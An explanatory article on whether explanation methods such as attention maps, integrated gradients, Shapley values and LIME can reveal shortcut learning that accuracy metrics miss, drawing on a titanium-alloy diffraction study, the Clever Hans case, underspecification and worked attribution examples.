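# Can explanations of a model's predictions verify learned patterns that accuracy metrics miss?

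## What does it mean to say that a model has learned a pattern?

Machine learning creates a computer program from examples. Engineers start with a general-purpose formula that contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and a collection of examples with known answers. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to those answers. The resulting formula is the model. Nobody specifies which regularities in the examples the model should use, and the finished numbers are usually too many for anyone to read, so researchers judge models mainly by how well they predict. Explanation methods, which report what a trained model's predictions depend on, offer a second check. One of the main hopes for them is that they will catch a model that gets right answers from the wrong evidence.

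A model of that sort appeared in a study of a titanium alloy that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026.

### The titanium-alloy study

The alloy is Ti–6Al–4V, which is titanium with about 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium. Its atoms form a hexagonal lattice in the alpha phase and a lattice of cubes, each with an extra atom at its centre, in the beta phase. To measure how much of a sample is in each phase, materials scientists send a narrow X-ray beam through it and record the scattered rays on a flat detector. Planes of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law, *n*λ = 2*d* sin θ, where *n* is a whole number. The two phases have different spacings, so each produces its own set of bright rings, called Bragg reflections. The more beta phase the sample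 contains, the brighter the beta rings are relative to the alpha rings. Calculating the amount of each phase from such an image by conventional methods takes a lot of manual work, so researchers would like to use a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, instead.

A model's target is the quantity it should predict, here the fraction of beta phase. A feature is any measurable part of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel or of a whole ring. To test a model, researchers keep some examples out of training (the test set) and compare the model's predictions on them with the correct answers. An accuracy metric is any score computed from this comparison. A common choice for a fraction is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and answer over the test set.

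Yue, Tripathi and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns*, trained networks for the same alloy on 3,008 experimental images and reached a mean squared error of 0.00026 on another 1,100. The square root of that is 0.016, so a typical prediction of the beta phase fraction was off by one or two percentage points. Conventional methods produced the "correct answers", so the score measures agreement with those methods, including any errors they make.

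Mehdi's team had only 250 experimental images, about a twelfth as many. A common remedy for such a shortage is fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on other data and continuing its training on the small set. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, published the day after the study, the team compared two networks with different earlier training, fine-tuning both on the same 250 images. The network IE was first trained on ImageNet, a large database of natural images. The network ISE was trained on ImageNet and then on simulated diffraction images. (The letters seem to stand for the stages: ImageNet, simulated, experimental.)

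Both networks were highly accurate on conventional tests, with similar results, though Radar Digital gives no figures. They differed in robustness tests, which check whether a model's predictions hold up under changed conditions, and in attention maps, which mark the regions of an image that weigh most in the network's calculation. IE had learned to use background textures and pixel noise, while ISE concentrated on the Bragg reflections. Someone choosing between them by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer ISE. This comparison of two networks on one alloy shows that networks with similar accuracy can learn different patterns on a real scientific task, but not how often that happens.

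A likely reason the simulated stage makes the difference is that in a simulated image the rings are what changes with the phase, and there are no quirks of a real detector for the network to learn instead. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already trained networks entirely on simulated images of this alloy in another 2024 paper, partly because they could know the true beta fraction exactly. They used 5,372 images, all pure alpha or pure beta, and tested the networks on 1,000 simulated images, most of them mixtures. Their best network had a mean squared error of 0.00094, which is a root-mean-square error of about three percentage points.

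Training only on simulated patterns can cause the opposite problem. *Neural Network-based Classification of Crystal Symmetries from X-Ray Diffraction Patterns* (2018), which covers the related task of sorting crystals by symmetry, warns that a network trained this way may mistake experimental noise for Bragg peaks, because computed patterns lack the noise and background of real ones. The paper's remedy was to add random noise and an artificial background to the computed patterns before training. ISE was trained on clean rings first and real noise afterwards, which may be why it avoided IE's problem without running into this one.

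### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

IE had learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the target in the data at hand but is not the one the task is about, and that can fail elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the idea formally. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and the relevant features are the ones used to solve the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In one of the survey's examples, from sheet-metal manufacturing, models predicted product quality from production speed and gave too little weight to the forces on the metal, which were what mattered.

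The word "intended" in this definition means that whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on what people decide the task is. The survey's running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Models that learn to sort them often rely on the background, since waterbirds usually appear in front of water. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is the spurious one. The photographs and the model are the same in both cases, so inspecting the model cannot show which task people intended.

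Reliance on shortcuts is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1904 Hans was answering questions about sums, calendars and musical tones by tapping a hoof, even for strangers when his owner was away. A commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports the experiments that explained his success. Hans got 90 to 100% of the questions right when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner did not.

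That result suggested that the questioner was giving some signal, and tests with large blinders showed that it was visual. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. The signal was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could control when Hans stopped tapping by making the same movement on purpose.

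In an earlier, less careful version of the blinder test, the blinders were smaller, and in 39 of 108 trials it was unclear whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted all of these as trials in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans answered more than half of the questions correctly when he could not see anyone, which suggested that he did not need a visual signal.

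### Reliance, informativeness and real-world validity

Hans had learned to stop at a movement of the questioner's head, which indicated the right answer as long as the questioner knew it, but he had not learned arithmetic. Whether he had learned a pattern depends on what we mean by that. The phrase "the model has learned X" is similarly ambiguous, and it can mean at least three different things when the model is a network and X is a feature of diffraction images.

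In one sense, a model has learned a pattern when it relies on a feature. A model *f* relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input fixed, changes the prediction *f*(*x*) for the kind of input the model receives. This definition doesn't involve the correct answers, so a model can rely on a feature that makes its predictions worse.

A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the target, so that learning the feature's value changes the probabilities of the target's values. In symbols, P(*y* | *x*ᵢ) differs from P(*y*), where *y* is the target and *x*ᵢ the feature. Informativeness is a property of the data, so one can establish it before any model exists.

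Real-world validity is a stronger claim than either. It means that the relation between feature and target also holds outside the original data set, for instance with another detector or another batch of metal.

Hans shows that a learner can keep relying on a cue after it stops being informative. When questioners did not know the answer, they jerked their heads at the wrong moment or not at all. Hans still depended on this movement as before, although it no longer carried any information about the sum.

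The alloy networks supply more combinations of reliance, informativeness and validity. IE relied on the background, if the maps and robustness tests are right. The background must also have been informative in those images, because a model that used only features unrelated to the target could do no better than guess the average every time, and IE scored well. Time may explain the connection. The images that Yue and colleagues used in 2024 were frames from videos of the alloy during heat treatment, and the beta fraction changed as the treatment went on. If Mehdi's 250 images came from a similar run, anything else that drifted during the run, such as the overall brightness of the background, would have drifted along with the beta fraction. This mechanism is a guess, but a relation of this kind would hold within the data set and fail if someone used a different detector or heated the metal on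 a different schedule. IE's pattern would then have reliance and informativeness without validity.

IE did not rely on the rings, even though they were present in the same 250 images. The rings were informative, since ISE made good predictions from them and Bragg's law holds in every laboratory. But a materials scientist could prove that the rings reveal the beta fraction without learning anything about IE.

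A relation can also be valid but uninformative in a particular data set. If all 250 samples had contained the same proportion of beta phase, the physics linking the brightness of the rings to the target would be unchanged, but no network could have learned the relation from those images, because the target would not have varied.

The claims are about different things, so they need different evidence. To show reliance, someone has to examine the trained model, either with an explanation method or by altering the input and watching the output. Statistics about the training data can't show it, as the case of IE and the rings illustrates. The alloy study used both methods, which matters because an attention map is itself the result of a calculation, and the prediction may not depend on the regions it marks. Pfungst likewise observed the head movements, then removed them and produced them at will.

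The evidence for informativeness is in the data. One could blank out the rings in every image, train a fresh network on what remains, and see whether it beats guessing the average. If it does, the background carries information about the beta fraction, whether or not IE uses it.

Showing that a pattern is valid requires data from another source or a well-supported theory of why the relation should hold, and preferably both. The rings have both, after more than a century of X-ray diffraction. Researchers could call ISE's pattern the right one because they already knew what Bragg reflections are. The attention map alone did not show that the network had discovered something true about titanium. If researchers had known nothing about diffraction, they could have seen from the two maps that the networks used different parts of the image, but not which network had learned the physically meaningful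 pattern.

Even all three together do not guarantee that a model is doing its intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some come from sampling, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the pictures of waterbirds and so is informative only in that collection. Others come from the world. Waterbirds are found near water more often than landbirds, so a model that classifies by background relies on an informative feature whose relation to the target holds well beyond the data set. It will still misclassify a landbird in front of a lake.

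The alloy could also have a shortcut of this second sort. If hotter samples gave both a brighter background and more beta phase in every laboratory, a network could predict the beta fraction quite reliably from the background, even on new data and with new detectors. The background would in effect be a proxy for temperature, so the prediction would be wrong for any sample whose phases had not adjusted to its temperature.

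## Why can a high test score not show which pattern a model uses?

Accuracy is calculated without considering which features a model used to make its predictions, so the two titanium-alloy networks could have similar scores even though one used the diffraction rings and the other used background noise.

### What a test score measures

Let ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) be the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction *f*(*x*) is when the correct answer is *y*. It could be the squared difference, or simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let P be the distribution behind the data, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs and answers occur together. The model's risk is its expected loss under P:

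R(*f*, P) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from P.

A test set is a sample from P, and the average loss on it estimates the risk. A larger test set only estimates the same risk more accurately.

If a second model *g* gives the same output as *f* on every input that can occur under P, every term in the average is the same for both models, so their scores are identical however large the test set is. The same holds for any other metric that uses only predictions and answers. Yet *f* and *g* may calculate their outputs from different features. For example, suppose that in a set of diffraction images the background is bright exactly when the beta rings are bright. A network that used only the background could then match a network that used only the rings on every image. Telling them apart would require an image with bright rings and a dark background, which has probability zero under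 P.

Testing whether a model relies on a feature requires changing that feature alone. If two features always vary together in the data, the test set contains no inputs where only one has changed, so the test score can't show which of them the model relies on.

Real models rarely agree on every input, but two models can still get the same score by making the same number of errors on different inputs. If each is right on 90% of the test set, they may fail on different tenths of it and so disagree on a fifth. Comparing their predictions case by case would show that they differ, but not which features each one uses.

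### An example with two hospitals

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects a disease in chest X-rays, and half of the patients have the disease. One cue is a shadow in the lung, which gives the right answer for 90% of patients at any hospital. Another is a small marker that technicians place on some images. Technicians at this hospital use the marker mostly on a ward for very sick patients, and its presence or absence gives the right answer for 95% of both sick and healthy patients. At a second hospital, technicians put the marker on half of all images regardless of the disease, so it gives the right answer for 50% of patients.

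A model that uses only the shadow scores 90% at both hospitals. A model that uses only the marker scores 95% at the first and 50% at the second, no better than chance. An engineer who selects by accuracy on data from the first hospital will choose the marker model.

More data from the first hospital would only make the engineer more confident in this choice. If the two cues make errors independently, they will disagree for about 140 of every 1,000 patients there, and the marker will be right for 95 and the shadow for 45. Training a model on both cues doesn't help, because the marker is about twice as likely to be right when they disagree, so the most accurate rule is to always follow the marker. The best possible model for the first hospital therefore gives the same labels as the marker model, and its accuracy also drops to chance at the second.

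The marker is still useful. At the first hospital, the marker model makes half as many errors as the shadow model. Across both hospitals, it makes fewer errors as long as fewer than one patient in nine comes from the second. But the engineer would be wrong to take the 95% score as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the disease.

Standard checks on the first hospital's data would not expose the problem:

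- **Cross-validation** divides the data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other nine. This shows whether a score came from a lucky split. But all ten parts come from the first hospital, and the marker is right about 95% of the time in each.
- **Calibration** compares a model's stated probabilities with actual frequencies. The marker model can give a 95% probability of disease when the marker is present and 5% when it is absent, and at the first hospital both numbers are exactly right. The shadow model can be just as well calibrated with 90% and 10%.
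- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. It comes to 0.95 for the marker model and 0.90 for the shadow model, so selecting by AUROC leads to the same choice as selecting by accuracy.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a general definition that fits this example. It splits the input *x* into two parts, *x*ᶜ and *x*ˢ. A model is potentially vulnerable to a spurious correlation if P(*x*ᶜ | *y*) is the same in training and in later use while P(*x*ˢ | *y*) is different. In this example, the shadow is *x*ᶜ and the marker is *x*ˢ. Both conditions compare training with later use, so data from only one of them can't show which cue is spurious.

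The relevant features in the example are also noisier than the spurious ones. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a shortcut under this condition.

### Underspecification

In the hospital example, the most accurate model for the available data was the wrong one. If the marker were instead right for only 90% of patients at the first hospital, the same as the shadow, each cue would be equally likely to be right when the two disagreed. A model would then score 90% whether it always followed the shadow, always followed the marker, or switched between them at random. The score would give no reason to prefer the shadow model, although it is the only one of the three that would still score 90% at the second hospital.

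D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this second problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on the training distribution. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They distinguished this from structural failure, in which a model has to use the spurious feature to get the best score. The original hospital example is a structural failure, so retraining would produce the same defect, whereas retraining under an underspecified procedure might produce a model with a different defect or none.

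One of their experiments directly measured a shortcut in models that differed only in their random seeds. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models had similar test scores, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then checked whether the models associated professions with a gender. For example, they compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". For each model, they correlated the difference between the two ratings across professions with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

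This correlation ranged from about 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and it was only weakly related to the test score. On a second task, identifying which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy varied only between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The correlation is an imperfect measure of reliance because it shows how closely a model's associations follow the job market, not how strongly they affect its ratings. Still, a developer who looked only at a model's test score would have had almost no idea how strong its correlation was.

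*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that, by definition, training minimises a risk estimated on data from one distribution, so it does not determine how the model performs on any other.

### How different are equally good models?

The statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Later researchers turned the name into a definition. For a family of models F, let L* be the lowest loss that any of them achieves on held-out data, and choose a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes within ε of the best:

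{*f* in F : L(*f*) ≤ L* + ε}.

Nobody can list all the networks in such a set, so researchers sample it by training many. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, this share was usually below 20%. The measure counts an image even if only one network out of 100 gives a different label. Any two networks with 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of images.

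Apicella and colleagues also compared the features that explanation methods ranked highest for pairs of networks that gave the same label to the same input. The rankings often differed, and on tabular data they differed most between networks that had started training from different random weights. The researchers caution that this is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms inside the networks.

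Explanations call for caution partly because the methods that produce them can themselves be random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this randomness from the model's own for SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature a number for its contribution. The study changed the model's random seed while keeping the explanation method's seed fixed, then did the reverse. Changing the model's seed generally made the larger difference on two small data sets, while changing the explanation method's seed did on two larger ones.

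*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) largely avoids this difficulty by studying logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight. Training penalised large weights, and each combination of data set and penalty strength has exactly one best set of weights. Bensmail fitted 10,000 of these models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients into training and test sets.

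The models were right for 98.4% of held-out samples on average, and accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly penalised models. But their lists of the 50 most important genes shared only about two-thirds of the genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions of the data, and for weakly penalised models in none. These counts come from LIME, an explanation method that is partly random, but SHAP, which is not random for this kind of model, also ranked the genes differently when the penalty changed.

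A likely reason is that many genes rise and fall together, so a model can shift weight from one to another with little loss of accuracy. The differences are a matter of degree, since nearly every gene has some weight in every model. They may not reflect different biology either, because Bensmail found no known group of related genes that separated the two ends in most of the divisions. Even so, a researcher who published one list as "the genes the model uses" would be reporting a result that depends on the penalty setting as well as the data.

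More accurate models sometimes agree with each other more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which covers 1,500 medical-imaging models, reports that increasing a model's capacity reduced conflicting predictions when it also improved accuracy. This is partly because models that make fewer errors can disagree on fewer cases. Even models that agree on every test case may rely on different features.

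### Clever Materials

One way to check whether a shortcut could explain a good score is to build a model that uses only that shortcut and see how well it scores. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) did this for data sets that chemists collected from published papers. A model trained on such data might take a bibliographic shortcut, guessing a material's properties by recognising whose work it resembles or when it was made. This could work because research groups specialise in certain materials and results in a field improve over the years.

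The study covered five tasks. Two were to predict whether metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules, withstand heat and whether they survive the removal of the solvent used to make them. The others were to predict the efficiency of solar cells made from perovskites (a family of crystals), the capacity of battery materials, and the wavelength of light from molecules for organic LEDs. The data sets ranged from about 2,100 to nearly 34,000 entries.

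For each task, Jablonka trained three types of model. A direct model predicted the property from a chemical description of the material. A metadata model used the same description to predict the authors, journal and year of the paper that reported the material. A proxy model predicted the property using only the metadata model's predictions. Jablonka compared the models by ten-fold cross-validation with random splits.

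The most striking results came from two tasks where the models had to identify the top 10% of materials. For heat stability, the proxy model had an accuracy of 0.901, compared with 0.923 for the direct model. For perovskites, the figures were 0.900 and 0.899. Jablonka describes the proxy as approaching the direct model on heat stability and comparable to it on perovskites.

These figures look less impressive when compared with the simplest rule, which is to always answer "no". If 10% of the materials are positive cases, that rule is right about 90% of the time. Jablonka's baseline instead guessed at random in proportion to how common each answer is, which has an expected accuracy of only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

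| Task | Direct model | Proxy model | Always "no" | Random guessing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat stability, top 10% | 0.923 | 0.901 | about 0.90 | about 0.82 |
| Perovskite efficiency, top 10% | 0.899 | 0.900 | about 0.90 | about 0.82 |

For every 1,000 frameworks in the heat-stability task, always answering "no" produces about 100 errors, while the proxy model makes 99 and the direct model makes 77. By this measure, the direct model learned something useful and the proxy model learned almost nothing, although their accuracies are only two percentage points apart. For perovskites, neither model does better than always giving the same answer, so their equal accuracies are not evidence that they learned the same thing, or that either learned anything. They may still have learned something, because a model could rank efficient materials above inefficient ones but rarely give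 any of them a probability above one half, and so answer "no" almost every time.

Metrics such as AUROC would show the difference, because a model that always answers "no" gets an AUROC of only 0.5. Jablonka acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on the metric. For heat stability, the proxy model's apparent success shrinks or disappears under some other metrics and when the task is to predict the temperature at which a material breaks down.

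The less dramatic results are more convincing. For solvent removal, the proxy model's accuracy was 0.655, lower than the direct model's, but it beat the simple baselines on every metric Jablonka tried. For the light-emitting molecules, its average error was between the direct model's and that of always predicting the mean, a comparison that a rare positive class can't distort. For battery capacity, the proxy model did no better than predicting the mean. So bibliographic shortcuts are available to different degrees in some of these data sets, but apparently not in all.

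In a similar study of drug molecules, *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) reported AUROC from the start. They trained a classifier to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule, then used only those guesses and a protein's identity to predict whether the molecule would act on that protein. The AUROC was 0.652, against 0.656 for a model that received the molecule's structure, and it varied by about 0.06 between random splits of the data. The gap was somewhat larger in average precision, which focuses on how well a model finds the positive cases (0.399 against 0.430). AUROC rules out a constant answer as the explanation for a score, but here it still couldn't distinguish a model based on structure from one based on authorship.

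Neither study shows that the direct models use authorship. A successful proxy model shows only that a model could get that score from authorship. The author guesses are calculated from the chemistry, so a proxy model may succeed partly because those guesses carry real chemical information. Blevins and Quigley could reconstruct much of a molecule's structural description from its author probabilities, and they conclude that style and structure are closely entangled in the data.

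### Can better test data separate the patterns?

Testing on another distribution is one way to tell the two models apart, but sometimes the original data are enough. At the first hospital, the marker is misleading for about 50 of every 1,000 patients. The marker model gets all 50 wrong, while the shadow model gets about 45 right. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. If patients are grouped by whether they are sick and whether they have the marker, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the marker model and 90% for the shadow model. An engineer who knew to check the marker could choose the right model without data from the second hospital.

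In practice, the informative groups can be tiny. In the experiments of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all data sets but one had only two examples in each minority group, and a model can get two examples right by luck. The researchers used scores on validation data to choose between versions of a model, but these scores overestimated performance on the final test and sometimes led to the wrong choice.

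The engineer also has to know about the marker. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, partly avoids this requirement for photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, where the background is the usual shortcut. A trained network handles most of the photographs with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and has to fit the exceptions one by one. A fixed disturbance of the input therefore flips its predictions for the exceptions far more often. Kumar used this to find the exceptions without labelling any backgrounds, then gave them more influence when retraining the network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

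This works only if the data contain exceptions, such as waterbirds that aren't in front of water. And although the method needs no group labels, calculating the 80.8% requires knowing the groups. Predicting how much performance will drop without a suitable test isn't reliable either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current algorithms for predicting a model's performance on a different distribution fail on data sets where groups are defined by a strong spurious correlation.

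Testing on more distributions rules out some patterns but doesn't leave only one. Two models that agree on every input from both hospitals will have the same scores at both, whatever features they use. Data from the second hospital expose the marker, but if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients on the same type of scanner, a model that recognises the scanner will still score well at both. To catch this, someone has to think of the scanner and find patients for whom it is misleading.

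Jablonka calls the range of possible confounders vast and often non-obvious, and suggests that AI agents could help by proposing and testing rival explanations for a model's success. That would add to the list of confounders to test, but tests can still only rule out confounders on the list. Explanation methods start from the trained model, so they might point to a cue that nobody had thought to test.

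## What do explanation methods calculate?

Most explanation methods produce an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. When features interact, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit between them, and methods differ in how they do it.

Suppose a model scores chest X-rays using *x*₁, the strength of a shadow in the lung, and *x*₂, the visibility of a technician's marker, both between 0 and 1. A higher score means that disease is more likely:

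*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂.

Suppose a model gives an image two points for a clear shadow. A clear marker adds one more point, but only if there is also a shadow, so an image with both scores 3. We could credit the marker with 1 point, because erasing it would lower the score to 2. We could also credit it with 0, because adding a marker to an image without a shadow doesn't change the score.

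### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient for a feature, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example, it is 2 + *x*₂ for the shadow and *x*₁ for the marker, which gives 3 and 1 for an image with both. Many people multiply each gradient by the feature's value, as they would a coefficient in a linear model. The products here are also 3 and 1. Their sum, 4, is more than the whole score because the point that requires both features is counted twice.

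Gradients can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a marker raises a network's predicted probability of disease to nearly 1, the output could be on a flat stretch like this, and the gradient for the marker would then be close to zero.

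Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a range of inputs. The range starts at a baseline *x*′, an input that represents the absence of the features (often a black image), and runs in a straight line to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

If the baseline is (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, α). The gradient for the shadow at each point is 2 + α, which averages 2.5, and the gradient for the marker is α, which averages 0.5. These averages add up to 3, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. Each integrated gradient is a feature's share of the change in score when all the features move together from the baseline to their actual values.

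### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For model explanation the players are the features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the features in *S*. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before *i*. So a Shapley value is the average change in output when a feature arrives, if the features arrive one at a time in random order.

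Two features can be added in two orders. If the shadow is first, it adds 2 and the marker then adds 1. If the marker is first, it adds nothing and the shadow then adds 3. Averaged over both orders, the shadow adds 2.5 and the marker adds 0.5, the same values that integrated gradients gives.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the point, *x*₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature half, because whichever is changed from its baseline value second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

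Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, too many to try in every order, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Integrated gradients need only about 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

Shapley values became popular partly because of a uniqueness theorem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, proves that they are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the theorem takes *v*, the model's output with some features absent, as given. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that there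 are many ways to define this output. The theorem gives a unique set of Shapley values for each definition, and these sets can be very different.

### The choice of baseline

One way to define a feature's absence is to replace the feature with its value in a baseline. So far the baseline has been an image with neither a shadow nor a marker. If the baseline has a marker but no shadow, its score is 0 and only the shadow differs from the image we are explaining, so both integrated gradients and Shapley values assign 3 to the shadow and 0 to the marker. If the baseline has a shadow but no marker, its score is 2, and both methods assign the whole difference of 1 to the marker.

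These answers are all correct, since each explains the difference from a different baseline image. But a user who wanted to know whether the model relies on the marker would see an attribution of zero if their chosen baseline happened to contain one. A black baseline can accidentally cause the same problem, because the factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) is zero for every black pixel. Integrated gradients therefore assign zero attribution to a black watermark, however much the network relies on it.

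A common response is to average over many baselines, such as real images from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several such methods and notes that averaging reduces dependence on any one baseline. The user still has to choose which collection of baselines to use. Someone who already suspects that the model relies on the marker would do better to use the same image with the marker removed as the baseline, which amounts to a simple experiment.

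### True to the model or true to the data?

People can fill in missing features from real data in two ways. The independent way draws the missing values from other cases regardless of the features that are present, while the conditional way draws them only from cases that match those features.

At the first hospital, for example, the shadow was right for 90% of patients and the marker for 95%. The marker-only model outputs 1 if there is a marker and 0 if not. For a patient whose image has both a shadow and a marker, the expected output is 0.5 when no features are known and 1 when the marker is known. If only the shadow is known, independent filling leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the marker comes from a random patient. Conditional filling raises it to 0.86, because 86% of patients with a shadow also have a marker, assuming the shadow and marker make errors independently.

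| Way of filling in | Credit to the shadow | Credit to the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Conditional filling gives more than a third of the credit to a feature the model never uses. Someone checking for shortcuts could conclude that the model was at least partly using the lung.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that independent filling is true to the model, conditional filling is true to the data, and neither is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health-survey data on 25,535 people, without letting it use body mass index. Independent filling gave body mass index no credit, but conditional filling gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference.

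They then tested each way of filling in features on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one by one, to see how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when the Shapley values came from independent filling. This result is close to a mathematical certainty for a linear model like this one, because the independent Shapley value is βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Setting the feature to the mean lowers the model's output by exactly that amount.

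The other task was to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Here conditional filling recovered more of the true genes. The model was a lasso, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional filling spread the credit over the group, which helped recover genes that the lasso had left out.

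Both ways of filling in features have practical problems. Independent filling can combine one person's waist measurement with another's body mass index, and the model's output for such an impossible person may mean little. Conditional filling requires estimating how all the features depend on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi show that simply using matching cases from the training data can give every feature the same credit whatever the model does. This happens when no other case shares any of a patient's exact values, because each value on its own then identifies the patient.

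Independent filling is better for determining what a model relies on, because it gives zero to any feature the model ignores. Conditional attributions mix how much the model relies on a feature with how informative that feature is. The two methods agree when features are statistically independent, but then a shortcut could not substitute for the relevant feature.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. It first divides the input into pieces, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies with random pieces removed, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model *g* to the outputs. Copies that are more similar to the original get more weight. Formally, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

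Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where π(*z*) is the weight of copy *z* and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of pieces that *g* may use. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They are the answer to the question of which pieces would best predict the model's output for similar inputs, if each piece had a fixed effect.

For the X-ray model there are four possible copies. If they all have the same weight, the coefficients are 2.5 and 0.5. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 2.67 and 0.67, and they approach 3 and 1 as the weights concentrate further on the original. So the width of the neighbourhood affects LIME much as the baseline affects the other methods.

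| Method | Shadow | Marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
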